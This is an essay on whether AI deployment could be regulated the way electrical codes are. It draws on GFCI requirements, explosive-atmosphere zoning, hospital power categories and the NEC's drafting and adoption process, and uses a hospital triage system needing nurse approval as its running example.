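# Tying AI Safeguards to the Place of Use: Electrical Codes as a Model for Regulating AI Deployment

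## What an electrical code does, and what copying it for AI would mean

An electrical code is a rulebook for installing wiring. The most widely adopted one in the United States is the National Electrical Code (NEC), which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body, publishes as NFPA 70. The NEC binds builders and electricians only where a state, county or city adopts it. Some of its rules require a protective device in a particular kind of place. Ordinary bathroom sockets, for example, must have a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI), a switch that cuts the power when current leaks out of the circuit, for instance through a person. The resident may plug in a new hair dryer or a twenty-year-old heater. According to *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, a GFCI socket protects against ground faults in whatever the user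 connects to it.

A legislature could regulate AI in the same way, by listing the places and activities in which people use it and requiring a specific safeguard in each, whichever AI product is used. Whether this is practical depends on the details of the electrical arrangement, beginning with the device.

### How a GFCI works

In a sound circuit, all the current that flows to an appliance along one wire comes back along the other. A GFCI passes both wires through a small transformer, which gives no signal while the two currents match. If some of the current returns by another path, such as through a person touching a metal tap, the currents differ, the transformer produces a voltage, and the electronics open the circuit. The US National Bureau of Standards' 1976 *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* describes this design, and today's devices work on the same principle.

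The type of GFCI that the NEC requires in homes, called Class A, must trip when the leak reaches 6 milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere) and must not trip below 4 mA, according to IAEI Magazine's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupter (GFCI) Protection*. A fuse or an ordinary circuit breaker is no substitute, because a current far too small to open it can still kill. The 1976 survey takes 500 ohms as the lowest likely resistance of a human body from hand to foot. At 120 volts, a body with that resistance carries 240 mA, which can stop the heart if it lasts but is only about a sixtieth of the current that opens a 15-ampere breaker.

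A GFCI cuts a shock short but does not prevent or weaken it. Vigstol (2025), in *GFCI Mythbusting*, stresses that current must already be flowing through the person before the device can react. It also does not help someone who grips both wires of a circuit at once, because the current going out then equals the current coming back.

How short the shock must be depends on its strength. The product standard for GFCIs, UL 943, sets a maximum trip time, and Schneider Electric's *How fast will a QO GFI and HOM GFI trip on ground*, a note from a manufacturer, gives the formula:

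T = (20 / I)^1.43

Here T is the longest permitted time in seconds and I is the leak in milliamperes, for leaks from 6 to 264 mA. The device may take 5.6 seconds at 6 mA but only 0.025 seconds at 264 mA. The range ends at 264 mA because that is the current that 132 volts, ten per cent above the normal supply, would drive through a 500-ohm body.

The single trip time of 25 milliseconds that popular accounts often give for GFCIs is correct only for the largest leaks. OSHA's *Construction eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency, uses the more careful wording "as little as 1/40 of a second" for the same figure. In *Remember that a UL label does not ensure safety*, a discussion on an electricians' forum, one participant suspected his GFCIs of breaking the standard because they took longer than 25 milliseconds to trip at a small leak. Another calculated 5.6 seconds at 6 mA from the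 clause in UL 943, which matches the result of Schneider Electric's formula.

Most adults can still let go of a live object at that current, so five seconds is less alarming than it sounds. The 1976 survey puts the safe limit for letting go at 9 mA for men and 6 mA for women, with no reliable figure for children. It also reports an analysis by Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), the testing organisation behind the standard, which found that staying under the curve should protect even a two-year-old from electrocution. A device built to a much stricter limit would react instantly to tiny disturbances and so would also cut off the power when there is no danger, which electricians call nuisance tripping.

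### How the list of places grew

The NEC started with other locations and added bathrooms later. The table lists the main additions for homes, drawn from the 1976 survey, the CPSC fact sheet, a timeline by the Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), and Mike Holt Enterprises' training guide *Changes to the National Electrical Code 2023*. ESFI also reports that yearly US electrocutions fell from 1,224 in 1975 to 249 in 2020.

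| Edition | Places added |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Sockets near swimming pools; outdoor sockets, from January 1973 |
| 1975 | Bathrooms |
| 1978 | Garages |
| 1987 | Kitchen counters within 6 feet of the sink; at least one basement socket |
| 1990 | Crawl spaces; unfinished basements |
| 1996 | All kitchen counters |
| 2005 | Within 6 feet of laundry and utility sinks |
| 2014 | Laundry areas; within 6 feet of a bathtub or shower |
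| 2023 | The whole kitchen |

Sources differ on how the code's GFCI rules began. The CPSC fact sheet dates a requirement for underwater pool lights to 1968, but the 1976 survey, written much closer to the event, found only a recommendation in the 1968 edition, and it covered sockets beside pools. The code also removed places from its list. The 1971 edition suggested GFCIs for boatyards and marinas, but the 1975 edition dropped the suggestion, apparently because boats leak some current even when nothing is wrong with them.

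People in the trade do not quite agree on what the listed places have in common. The Mike Holt guide summarizes the rules as "where there is water you need a GFCI". Vigstol (2026), in *Safety Requirements in the NEC*, calls this a myth and says the hazard comes from a good alternative path for the current, such as metal pipes or a concrete floor in contact with the earth. He overstates this slightly when he writes that water has nothing to do with it, because wet skin may have only a hundredth of the resistance of dry skin, according to the 1976 survey. But an electrician fitting out a bathroom doesn't need to settle the question. The code uses the type of room as a proxy for the hazard, so anyone can apply the rule without working out the path of a fault.

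### The form of the rule, and who does what

The 2023 text, which Mars Electric's *210.8 Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupter Protection for Personnel* reproduces, opens by requiring "a listed Class A GFCI" and then gives the places. Reduced to its skeleton, the rule is:

If a place has feature X, then device Y, tested to standard Z, must be present.

In the bathroom rule, X is an area with a sink and at least one other fixture, such as a toilet, bathtub or shower. Y is a Class A GFCI that people can easily reach. Z is UL 943, which applies because the rule requires the GFCI to be "listed". The rule does not mention the appliance. One awkward consequence, which Vigstol points out in his 2025 article, is that a kitchen socket must have a GFCI even if the refrigerator's manufacturer warns against using one.

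The full rule is more complicated. It exempts the hidden socket inside a bathroom exhaust fan, for example, and one part of the same section requires GFCIs for certain products wherever they are installed, including vending machines, dishwashers and, since 2023, electric ranges and clothes dryers. Some hazards come from the machine itself, and the drafters of the NEC did not rely on location alone.

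Requiring a "listed" GFCI divides the work among several bodies. The code specifies where a GFCI must go, and the product standard specifies how the device must perform and how laboratories test it. An independent laboratory tests a manufacturer's product and lists it if it passes. The authority having jurisdiction, a public body or inspector, interprets and enforces the code in a given place. Hofkin's *High-Frequency Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters* describes a recent change that involved several of these bodies. In August 2025, UL Standards & Engagement revised UL 943 to add an optional rating for GFCIs that serve modern appliances. The NFPA issued the 2026 NEC the same month, with a note that points to the new rating, and UL Solutions, a testing company, lists the devices.

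According to the 1976 survey, the testing laboratory UL was careful to "list" products and never to "approve" them, because a private organisation has no authority to approve anything. In practice, its listing often determined whether a product was approved. Chicago's electrical code makes a laboratory's label a legal requirement. Under *14E-1-100 Definitions*, equipment cannot be approved without the label of a recognised testing laboratory, and a manufacturer's own certificate is not accepted.

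Keeping the device standard separate from the list of rooms that need the device also lets each change without the other. From January 2003, UL required new GFCIs to pass new, tougher tests for problems such as moisture, voltage surges and reversed wiring. CPSC staff expected these tests to make the devices markedly more reliable, and the list of rooms did not have to change.

### What an AI rule can attach to

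An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer, a score or a command. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. An AI system is the product as people use it, including the model, the surrounding software and the access to data that it needs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a company's software. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the provider is the party that develops or commissions an AI system and markets it, and the deployer is the party that uses it.

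In an AI code modeled on the electrical one, a deployment setting is the place where an AI system is used, the activity it is used for and the group of people it affects. A safeguard is a specific protective measure that a rule requires, such as a device, a human approval step, a log or a limit on permissions.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. The company that sells the system is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and triage in that emergency department is the deployment setting. A rule modeled on an electrical code might require that, if an AI system ranks emergency patients, a nurse must confirm each ranking before it takes effect, using an approval screen that an independent laboratory has tested to a published standard. The same rule would apply if the hospital changed providers.

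Lawmakers could instead attach their requirements to the model or the company. A rule on the model might require its developer to test it for dangerous abilities before release. Such a rule covers every use at once, but lawmakers must decide what is safe without knowing whether the model will draft birthday greetings or rank patients. A rule on the company might require trained staff, a risk assessment or a licence. It can govern conduct that no device could measure, but it depends a good deal on the company's own diligence. A rule on the setting covers any model used there, including models not yet built, but it gives no protection in settings that lawmakers did not think to list.

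Electrical safety uses all of these. Besides the rules on places, the United States has licensing for electricians and limits on how much current an appliance may leak. The rules on places depend on these limits. The 1976 survey reports a 1969 standard that allowed a portable appliance to leak no more than 0.5 mA. A GFCI senses the total leakage on its circuit, so ten appliances at that limit could together reach 5 mA and make it cut the power even though none was faulty. Some older appliances, built to a limit of 5 mA, could trip it alone. A safeguard in the hospital would likewise depend on what the model's developer had done beforehand, because a nurse who must confirm rankings cannot make up for a system that is wrong half the time.

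### Four tests

The question, then, is whether AI law can attach named safeguards to deployment settings as the NEC attaches GFCIs to bathrooms. Four tests apply to any rule of this kind:

1. Can people recognise the setting?
2. Is there a safeguard that works?
3. Can the authorities keep the rule current?
4. Can someone check compliance?

A bathroom is easy to identify, though even there officials have had to clarify the definition. The City of Statesboro's *NEC Code Changes for Residential 2023* (2025), a guide from a city in Georgia, specifies that "bathroom" means the entire area, whether or not a door divides it. Other entries are less precise. The 2023 edition added buffet serving areas in commercial buildings without giving a distance, which may cause enforcement problems, according to the Mike Holt guide. AI settings have no equivalent of plumbing to identify them. A chatbot that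 an employer bought for writing letters becomes a hiring tool when a manager pastes in job applications.

Early evidence on whether GFCIs work was good but mixed. The 1976 survey describes an experiment in which Archer Gordon, of the company Statham Instruments, gave 2,400 shocks to anaesthetised dogs through commercial GFCIs. The 1,600 shocks that ran from limb to limb caused no ventricular fibrillation, the disordered heart rhythm that usually causes death in an electrocution. The 800 shocks across the chest, a path that is unlikely in human accidents, caused 36 cases. UL also placed 100 devices around the country for eighteen months and recorded 82 trips, of which 46 appeared to come from real faults and 26 from thunderstorms, while ten had no known cause. Ford and McCormack (1976), in *Investigation of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, a US Army study, saw 36 of 138 devices fail completely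 in laboratory tests, many of them under damp or radio interference, but still recommended their continued use on building sites. The NEC already required GFCIs by then. A code can require an imperfect safeguard, but the safeguard needs a measurable job. A GFCI checks that the current going out matches the current coming back, but it is much less obvious what an AI safeguard should measure.

Keeping a rule current is harder when the equipment changes. Energy-saving motors in newer appliances leak current at high frequencies, for which UL 943 long set no requirements. Jiang (2023), *Study of High-Frequency Spectrum for 120 V Household Appliances*, reports tests that began in late 2019. One refrigerator had compatibility problems with six of ten GFCI models, even though its leakage was within the limit as the appliance standard measures it. UL 943 was revised to deal with the problem in August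 2025, about six years after the tests began. A delay that long would be a bigger problem for AI, which changes faster than refrigerators do. Even a prompt revision would not reach everyone at once, because states and cities adopt different editions of the NEC and add their own amendments, as Schneider Electric's *Residential GFCI protection* (2026) warns electricians.

Compliance is simple to check on the day of installation. The inspector looks for the laboratory's mark and presses the test button, which creates a small artificial leak and should cut the power. After that, the resident is responsible for the monthly test, which the 1976 survey described as impractical to enforce in homes. Still, the wiring stays as the inspector saw it until somebody alters it. An AI provider, by contrast, may be able to replace the model overnight, from another country, without the hospital doing anything.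 An inspection from the week before would then have covered a different system.

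## How places are sorted by hazard and matched to equipment

For bathrooms, the code sets a yes-or-no requirement for a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI). Rules for petrol stations, refineries and hospitals are more demanding because someone must first grade each space by its hazard, and the grade determines which equipment may go there.

### Zones for explosive atmospheres

An explosive atmosphere is a mixture of air with flammable gas, vapour, mist or dust in which a flame, once lit, spreads through the whole mixture. A spark from an ordinary switch or motor can ignite it. Protected equipment costs more, so engineers work out how often gas will be present in each place and reserve the best-protected equipment for where it will be present most often. The European Union's *Directive 1999/92/EC* (1999), a law on protecting workers from explosions, defines three zones for gases and matches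 them to three categories of equipment. The hours in the table come from *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

| Zone | Explosive gas mixture | Rule of thumb, hours a year | Permitted equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present continuously, for long periods or frequently | More than 1,000 | Category 1 |
| 1 | Likely to occur occasionally in normal operation | 10 to 1,000 | Category 1 or 2 |
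| 2 | Unlikely in normal operation, and brief if it occurs | Less than 10 | Category 1, 2 or 3 |

Zone 1 covers a hundredfold range, from ten hours a year (about 0.1% of the year) to a thousand (about 11%). No authority has officially adopted these figures, and HSE considers a qualitative judgement good enough for most sites.

An explosion needs gas and a source of ignition at the same moment. Where gas is nearly always present, equipment must stay safe even when part of it breaks. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/34/EU* (2014), Category 1 equipment can meet this requirement with a second, independent means of protection that still works if the first fails. Where gas appears for a few hours a year, equipment that is safe in normal operation is usually enough, because an explosion would require a fault and a leak at the same time.

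The choice of equipment also depends on the type of gas. Equipment in temperature class T4, for example, has a surface no hotter than 135 °C, so it suits only gases that ignite above that temperature. If several flammable materials may be present, equipment throughout the area must suit the one that needs the strictest protection.

Zones are graded by how often gas appears, not by how severe an explosion would be. A spot beside a crowded canteen can therefore get the same grade as one in an empty yard. Where an explosion would have severe consequences, HSE advises sites to use better equipment or control activities more tightly, and generally not to enlarge the zone. Zoning studies also leave out catastrophes such as a ruptured tank, which need a separate analysis.

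The United States has an older scheme, which entered the NEC in 1931 according to EC&M's *Navigating the NEC's Requirements for Hazardous (Classified) Locations*. It sorts locations by material into Class I for gases and vapours, Class II for dust, and Class III for fibres such as cotton. Each class is then split into Divisions by how likely the material is to be present. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Hazardous (Classified) Locations*, a Class I location is in Division 1 if ignitable gas may be present in normal operation, or often because of repairs or leaks. It is also in Division 1 if one breakdown could both release gas and make the electrical equipment fail. In Division 2, closed containers or ventilation normally keep the gas away. Division 1 therefore covers roughly the same locations as Zones 0 and 1 together. The NEC has also offered the zone system since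 1996 but forbids using both systems for the same location.

### Drawing the zones around a fuel pump

Petrol vapour is heavier than air and gathers near the ground, so the hazardous space around a pump is wide and low. London Fire Brigade's *Risk Assessments for Petrol Dispensing Premises* (2020) extends it 4.1 metres from the point where the hose joins the pump. *Fire & Explosion Risks in Service Stations*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, extends it by the length of the hose plus half a metre, up to a height of 1.2 metres.

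In both countries, this space is Zone 1 if the pump has no vapour recovery, and Zone 2 if a vapour recovery system is drawing fumes from the car's tank back through the nozzle. Some other parts of the site are Zone 0, such as an underground chamber where the delivery tanker connects its hose.

Suppose the owner wants to put a small electric sign at knee height, two metres from the pump. With vapour recovery, a Category 3 sign is enough; otherwise the sign must be Category 1 or 2. An ordinary sign will do ten metres from the pump, clear of the tanks and vents. Inside the tanker chamber, only Category 1 equipment is permitted, such as an "intrinsically safe" sensor whose circuit carries too little energy to ignite the vapour.

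The cheaper Category 3 sign is acceptable only while the vapour recovery system works, because the sign's location becomes Zone 1 if the system breaks down and the station keeps selling petrol.

American rules define the hazardous areas around the same pump differently. Under OSHA's *Flammable liquids*, Division 1 covers the lowest 4 feet inside the pump's casing and extends 18 inches out from it. Outdoors, Division 2 reaches 20 feet from the casing but only 18 inches above the ground. Only explosion-proof motors are permitted in Division 1, according to PEI's *Classified Area*, a trade glossary. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry measures the extended hose and adds two feet when the tank and its dispenser stand behind a containment wall.

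Petrol vapour behaves much the same in London, Cork and Minnesota, so the exact distances are partly convention. They are still useful because the installer and the inspector can both check them with a tape measure.

Authorities differ even on diesel, which gives off much less vapour than petrol. EC&M's *Preventing Fires at the Gas Pump* treats the area around an American diesel pump as unclassified, although its wiring must meet the stricter rules where it crosses the classified area around a petrol pump. In Britain, the Energy Institute's trade guide, *Design, construction, modification, maintenance and decommissioning of filling stations* (2024), includes a drawing of a temporary hazardous area for refuelling with diesel.

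### Hospitals: grading by what a failure would do

NFPA 99, the NFPA's code for health care facilities, grades systems and spaces by what would happen to people if the equipment failed. Crowley's *Defining Risk* turns the grading into a short series of questions about how losing a system would affect a patient. Death puts the system in Category 1, injury in Category 2, discomfort in Category 3, and no effect in Category 4. The questions simplify the code a little. In the 2018 text that King County's *Medical gas categories and definitions* reproduces, Category 1 also includes major injury, and staff and visitors count as well as patients.

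As in the ATEX scheme, 1 is the most demanding category, but these numbers grade the hazard rather than the equipment. NIH's *Electrical Design of Healthcare Facilities* (2026) explains that the grade determines what backup power a space needs. A Category 1 space needs a Type 1 system, with at least two independent power sources and a generator that starts within ten seconds. Its wiring has three separate branches: one for exit lights and alarms, one for patient care, and one for major equipment such as suction pumps. A Category 2 space may instead have a Type 2 system, which lacks the patient-care branch. Category 3 and 4 spaces need no such system.

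Before its 2012 edition, NFPA 99 set the level of protection by the type of building. By then hospitals were moving many treatments into office buildings and outpatient clinics, so building type was becoming a less reliable guide to the danger. The level now depends on the space's category, which is based on the most hazardous procedure planned there. Crowley advises asking clinical staff which procedure that is. The hospital's governing body assigns the category, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How to use NFPA 70 for patient spaces in health care facilities*. A hospital may restrict the procedures in a room to qualify for a lower category and a cheaper system. If it later introduces a riskier procedure there, it must reassess the room and meet the higher category's requirements.

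This is fairer to the patient in the office building, but it makes inspection harder because inspectors can no longer tell the required level of protection from the type of building. They now rely heavily on written risk assessments. The federal agency that runs Medicare does not ask hospitals to submit these in advance, but it expects to find them at inspections.

### Maker and user under the ATEX directives

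The EU divides responsibility for explosive atmospheres between two laws, which engineers call ATEX, from the French for "explosive atmospheres".

Directive 2014/34/EU requires manufacturers to assign each product to a category, which legally sets its "intended use". They must then design the product to meet the directive's safety requirements, document the result and mark the category on the product. The required proof of compliance becomes stricter as the hazard rises. For Category 3, the manufacturer may do the checks itself. For Category 1, and for electrical equipment in Category 2, an independent testing body authorised by a member state normally has to examine the design, with further checks on production. An importer or distributor who alters a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties.

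Directive 1999/92/EC requires employers to sort the workplace into zones, install equipment of the matching category, train staff and, where necessary, put warning signs at the entrances. Employers must record the zones and precautions in an "explosion protection document" before work begins, and revise it after any significant change to the workplace, the equipment or the organisation of the work. Someone competent in explosion protection must also verify the safety of the whole workplace before its first use. Employers may install a different category of equipment if they give a reason in the document based on a risk assessment.

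The maker of a lamp and the owner of a petrol station need to share only the category on the label and the instructions, so the maker does not have to see the station and the owner does not have to open the lamp. If a Category 3 lamp ignites vapour in Zone 1, the employer installed the wrong lamp. If a Category 2 lamp ignites vapour there even though the employer installed and maintained it properly, the maker is probably at fault.

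### What makes the sorting work

The grade depends on things an engineer can see, such as vents, hoses, pipe joints and the ventilation around them. Some judgement remains, since British law lets employers size a zone by any suitable method, as HSE notes. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Equipment and protective systems for use in potentially explosive atmospheres* describes zoning as a job for a small team that includes a process or chemical engineer, an electrical engineer and the manager who runs the plant.

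The hazard also stays roughly where the drawing shows it, because pumps and tanks don't move. Delivery tankers do move, but HSE treats the area around them as hazardous only during fuel transfer. Even a new wall can change a zone by blocking ventilation, so HSE tells its assessors to check that a site's procedure for modifications covers zoning.

Someone must be responsible for the boundary of a hazardous zone and for what crosses it. *Special locations* (Bourhill and Dallimore, 2012) describes British filling stations where a general contractor wired the shop, a specialist wired the pumps, and the two coordinated poorly. Some contractors gave the shop a type of earthing that had been banned at British filling stations since 1989 because stray current could return through the site's metalwork and cause a spark near the fuel. The shop was outside the hazardous zones, but it housed the switchgear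 for the whole site.

Finally, people other than the employer can check the zone drawings for errors. These checks are needed because the employer who draws the zones also pays for the equipment, and so has a financial reason to understate the hazard. HSE expects many employers to argue against zoning their storage yards, since lift trucks certified for hazardous areas are expensive. Its inspectors check whether anyone has moved a boundary arbitrarily to avoid a zone's restrictions. In Ireland, HSA wants the drawings available at the station at any time, and a competent electrician must test the installation every three years. Even so, Ennis, a process safety consultant, lists incorrect classification among the recurring faults in such assessments.

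Grading a place too high also causes problems. HSE describes a proposal to classify an entire aircraft hangar as Zone 1, although staff would only rarely handle fuel warm enough to give off flammable vapour. The floor needed regular sweeping, and a cleaning machine certified for Zone 1 was hard to find. HSE recommended more realistic zones, with special instructions for the rare occasions when the fuel was more volatile. It advised against a standing exception for an ordinary machine.

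Zoning does not suit every hazard. A furnace's flame is always present, so the operator has to rely on sound pipes and on detecting and isolating leaks quickly. According to HSE's *Hazardous area classification and Laboratory operations*, most laboratories have no tradition of zoning and usually control the risk in other ways, although fires and occasional explosions do occur. A general office chatbot is more like a laboratory than a petrol pump because its tasks change by the hour.

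### What an AI grade could depend on

AI systems give off no vapour, so lawmakers would have to grade places by other features. Four look usable, and the table applies them to a hospital.

| Feature of the setting | Lower grade | Higher grade | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Staff who need a meeting room | Emergency patients | The department's description of its work |
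| Whether harm can be reversed | An error in a draft letter | Treatment that comes too late | Clinical judgement, incident reports |
| What the system may do without approval | Suggest an order for the queue | Reorder the queue | Permission settings |
| What it is connected to | Only the text that staff type in | Patient records and drug orders | List of accounts and access rights |

Who is affected is fairly easy to establish and changes slowly. It is also the main concern behind many of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Considering who is affected along with reversibility comes close to the questions in NFPA 99. But those questions concern the loss of a system, and staff notice a power cut at once. A triage system can keep running while it ranks a dying patient last, so the question for AI would have to be what happens if the output is wrong and nobody notices.

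Permissions and connections affect how easily a wrong output leads to a harmful act. An inspector can read both from the system's settings, which is an advantage over having to judge a model's quality. Unlike a fuel pump, however, they are not fixed. An administrator can add a connection in a minute, and an agent may cross several connected systems in a single task. A low grade might also depend on a nurse approving each ranking, much as Zone 2 at the pump depends on working vapour recovery. If the nurse starts approving rankings without reading them, the department moves to a higher grade even though no setting has changed.

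The ATEX division of duties could carry over to AI if providers and deployers graded places on the same scale. A provider would certify its triage system for a stated grade, such as departments where a nurse confirms every ranking. The hospital would grade its department, buy a system to match and keep a short record of the four features, which it would revise whenever it added a connection or removed an approval step. Like the employer with the lift trucks, the hospital would save money by choosing a low grade. An inspector would therefore need other evidence to check the hospital's record against, and could start with the system's logs from the past month.

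## How an electrical code is drafted, adopted and revised

Committees write the lists of rooms, zones and devices that electricians and inspectors apply. Fire insurers began this practice because they paid for fire damage.

### The insurers' rules

Around 1880, mills, theatres and shops began to install arc lamps, which make light with a continuous spark between two carbon rods and can drop pieces of hot carbon. Much of the wiring for these lamps was poorly insulated, and electricians had not agreed on how thick a wire should be for a given current. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, issued requirements for electric lighting in 1881. In Britain, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians, the forerunner of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, published the first national wiring rules in 1882. Their purpose, stated in the title, was to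 prevent fire.

Insurers could enforce wiring rules without a legislature by refusing to cover a building or charging its owner more. But by 1895 different bodies had written five rival codes in the United States. Insurers, engineers, architects and manufacturers met in New York in 1896 to merge them, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) has sponsored it since 1911. Insurance is still one of the interest categories the NFPA uses to classify its committee members.

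### Three years from one edition to the next

Eighteen code-making panels write the NEC, each responsible for certain articles. IEC, an association of electrical contractors, has a representative on every panel and lists the other members as manufacturers, inspectors, users, labour, consumers, testing laboratories and special experts. Under NFPA rules, no single interest may normally hold more than a third of a panel's votes.

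A simple majority can carry a motion at a panel's meeting, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*, but the written ballot afterwards is decisive. Caldwell (2025) reports in *NEC CMP-12 Second Draft FINAL Ballot Results (A2025)* that passing this ballot requires yes votes from more than half of the members eligible to vote and from at least two-thirds of those who return a ballot.

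The rules allow manufacturers at most seven seats on a panel of 21. Seven manufacturers cannot pass a revision alone, because it needs 14 votes when everyone returns a ballot. They cannot block one alone either, because the other 14 members can pass it without them. But if two of those 14 do not vote, the revision needs 13 of the 19 ballots and only 12 other members are voting, so the manufacturers can block it. Two missing ballots is a realistic number, since two members of panel 12, which has 21 seats, did not return theirs in January 2025.

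A correlating committee checks that the panels' texts are consistent with one another. To pass revisions of its own, it needs three-quarters of returned ballots (NFPA, 2025).

The table shows the 2026 edition at each stage. The counts come from Holt's *Top 25 Changes in the 2026 National Electrical Code* (2025). The dates come from NFPA records, the Electrical Association's *Breaking Down some of the NEC 2026 First Draft* and Hofkin's *The Coordination Between Model Codes and Standards*.

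| Stage | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Public input closes | 7 September 2023 | 3,933 inputs |
| NFPA posts the first draft | 10 July 2024 | 1,507 first revisions |
| Public comment closes | 28 August 2024 | 1,800 comments |
| Panels ballot the second draft | Winter 2024–25 | 894 second revisions |
| Members meet in Las Vegas | 19–20 June 2025 | 63 certified amending motions |
| Standards Council issues the edition | 20 August 2025 | |

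Anyone may propose a change by submitting a public input, which must include a reason, called its substantiation. The panels then meet and draft first revisions. One input may lead to several revisions, and several inputs may be combined into a single revision. The public then comments on the draft. IEC gives ten weeks for this, but people had seven for the 2026 edition. Commenters may not raise new subjects, because nobody outside the panel would get a chance to object to them. A panel that rejects an input or a comment must give a written reason.

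Anyone still dissatisfied with the second draft can give notice of a motion for the NFPA's annual members' meeting. A committee of the Standards Council, the body that oversees all NFPA codes, certifies the motions that follow the rules. If the members pass a motion, it normally goes back to the panel, which must approve it by a two-thirds vote. If the panel refuses, the text reverts to the previous edition, as one participant explains in *2026 NEC Motions Commitee Report Released*. A motion that only restores the old text needs no panel ballot, under the rules in the motions report (NFPA, 2025). The procedure therefore favours the existing code whenever the panel and the members disagree.

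The last resort is an appeal to the Standards Council, within twenty days of the posted results.

### One sentence about car chargers

Most changes attract little notice. One example is a sentence that panel 12 added about sockets for electric cars. Charging runs for hours, so the NEC requires the circuit's rating to exceed the charger's current by 25 per cent. A charger that draws 32 amperes needs a 40-ampere circuit. But another section lets electricians put a 50-ampere socket on a 40-ampere circuit. A resident might buy a charger that draws 40 amperes, find that its 50-ampere plug fits, and run the wiring at its full rating all night with no margin.

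Public Input 4206 led to a first revision requiring a charger's plug rating to be at least 125 per cent of the charger's own. The correlating committee asked whether the cord needed a rule too, and the panel replied that another section covered the cord. In August 2024 the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) described the 40-ampere problem in a public comment and proposed two sentences to fix it. One would have limited charger circuits to five standard ratings, and the other would have forbidden a 50-ampere socket on a 40-ampere circuit.

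The panel wrote NEMA's second sentence into a second revision (SR) of its own, although NFPA's published comment report lists the panel's action as "Rejected but see related SR". The revision passed by 18 votes to 1. The one opponent thought the sentence unnecessary because an existing section already applied. Nobody brought a certified motion against the revision, so it went to the Standards Council with the rest of the edition.

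### When the Standards Council overruled a panel

Another proposal before panel 12, Public Input 1440, went through every stage. The 2023 edition required GFCI protection for sockets used to charge cars, and the proposal was to extend the requirement to all "outlets", a term that includes the point where a charger is wired permanently into the building.

Permanently wired chargers already have a leakage cut-off, which on public models trips at 15 to 20 mA. A Class A GFCI upstream must trip by 6 mA, so it will usually cut the power first. The charger's own device can retry after a passing disturbance such as snow or damp, but someone has to reset a tripped breaker, and in an apartment building the driver may be unable to reach it.

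Several commenters made these points. Minnesota's labour department, which reports more than 170,000 electrical inspections a year, asked for the evidence behind the extension and warned of unwanted tripping. The panel gave at least seven comments the same one-sentence reply, that it had expanded the section "to ensure a safe electrical installation". But it accepted Siemens's point that a GFCI on the supply side of a direct-current charger cannot detect a fault on the car's side. The second draft exempted those chargers and delayed part of the rule until 2029 to give industry time to develop the devices. The revision passed by 16 votes to 3.

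Of the 63 certified motions for the members' meeting, 37 concerned the article on charging electric vehicles, and 11 of those challenged this rule. Many were duplicates, which the NFPA grouped for debate. The motion to remove the rule failed at the meeting. Rodney McGee, an engineer who chairs charging standards for the car industry, then appealed with the support of carmakers and charging companies. *Standards Council Meeting August 18th* (brycenesbitt, 2025) reproduces the appeal, in which McGee reports that a type of electric school bus in commercial use could not charge through a Class A GFCI, and argues that nobody had documented an injury that the rule would have prevented.

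The same participant, an opponent of the rule, reports that a Schneider Electric representative defended it at the hearing on the ground that about a fifth of public chargers are broken and technicians have to repair them. The hazard is real, but training and switching off the supply already address it. The Council removed the new requirement, finding "a clear and substantial basis upon which to overturn the results" in a ruling quoted by Snyder, an electrical foreman. *Standards Council Meeting August 18th* quotes MotorTrend, which called the decision rare and added that the person behind the original proposal later described it as a joke. He had already asked the panel to reverse it.

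The procedure corrected the mistake, but only at the last step, after two panel ballots and a floor vote. The correction also depended on opponents who had test data and available engineers. The Council denied two appeals from the ACCA (2025), the air-conditioning contractors' association, about unwanted tripping of their own equipment. Under an AI code, hospitals and schools might struggle as much as small contractors do to produce evidence of that quality.

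### Emergency changes and future dates

Between editions, the NFPA can issue a tentative interim amendment (TIA), an emergency change to the code. The requirements are stricter than for an ordinary revision. At least three-quarters of the votes must support both the technical merit of the change and its emergency nature, according to a 2013 NFPA notice.

In the car-charger dispute, for example, a task group ordered by the Standards Council found that inspectors still disagreed about permanently wired chargers, even within the same authority, partly because of a separate rule for outdoor outlets. The group proposed an amendment, TIA 1892, to limit the charging rule expressly to sockets, and NFPA (2026) published it for comment. *NEC CC Proposed TIA No. 1892 FINAL CC BALLOT RESULTS* (Caldwell, 2026) shows that the correlating committee voted 8 to 2 in favour, exactly the number of votes needed.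 But that committee was voting only on whether the amendment fitted the rest of the code. The code did not change because the amendment had already failed at the panel, as a member noted in a comment on the ballot.

Panels can also write a rule before the means to comply exist. The 2026 edition requires laboratory listing for medium-voltage equipment only from 2029, or from 2032 at the higher voltages, because laboratories lack the facilities to test it. An AI code could likewise require, for example, a tested approval screen in emergency departments from a fixed date. Manufacturers would then know to expect a market for it. If nobody built a good screen in time, the authorities would need a quick way to postpone the date.

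### Turning the text into law

The Standards Council issues a privately written text, which becomes law only when a state, county or city enacts it. IAEI Magazine (2020) distinguishes states that impose one edition everywhere, states that leave the choice to local governments, and hybrids that allow some local flexibility. NFPA describes the NEC as "Enforced in all 50 states", which is true only if local adoption counts. Kansas has not adopted the NEC statewide, according to the state-by-state table of Mike Holt Enterprises. Neither has Arizona, where NEMA's *Adoption of the National Electrical Code by State or Local Jurisdiction* found that Phoenix and Tucson had moved straight from the 2011 edition to the 2017 one.

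Eaton and BHS, both manufacturers, publish counts of the states using each edition of the National Electrical Code (NEC). Eaton's figures are for 1 October 2025, and BHS's *State by State Guide to NEC Adoption* (2026) has later ones.

| Edition in force | States, October 2025 (Eaton) | States, 2026 (BHS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 25 |
| 2020 | 19 | 15 |
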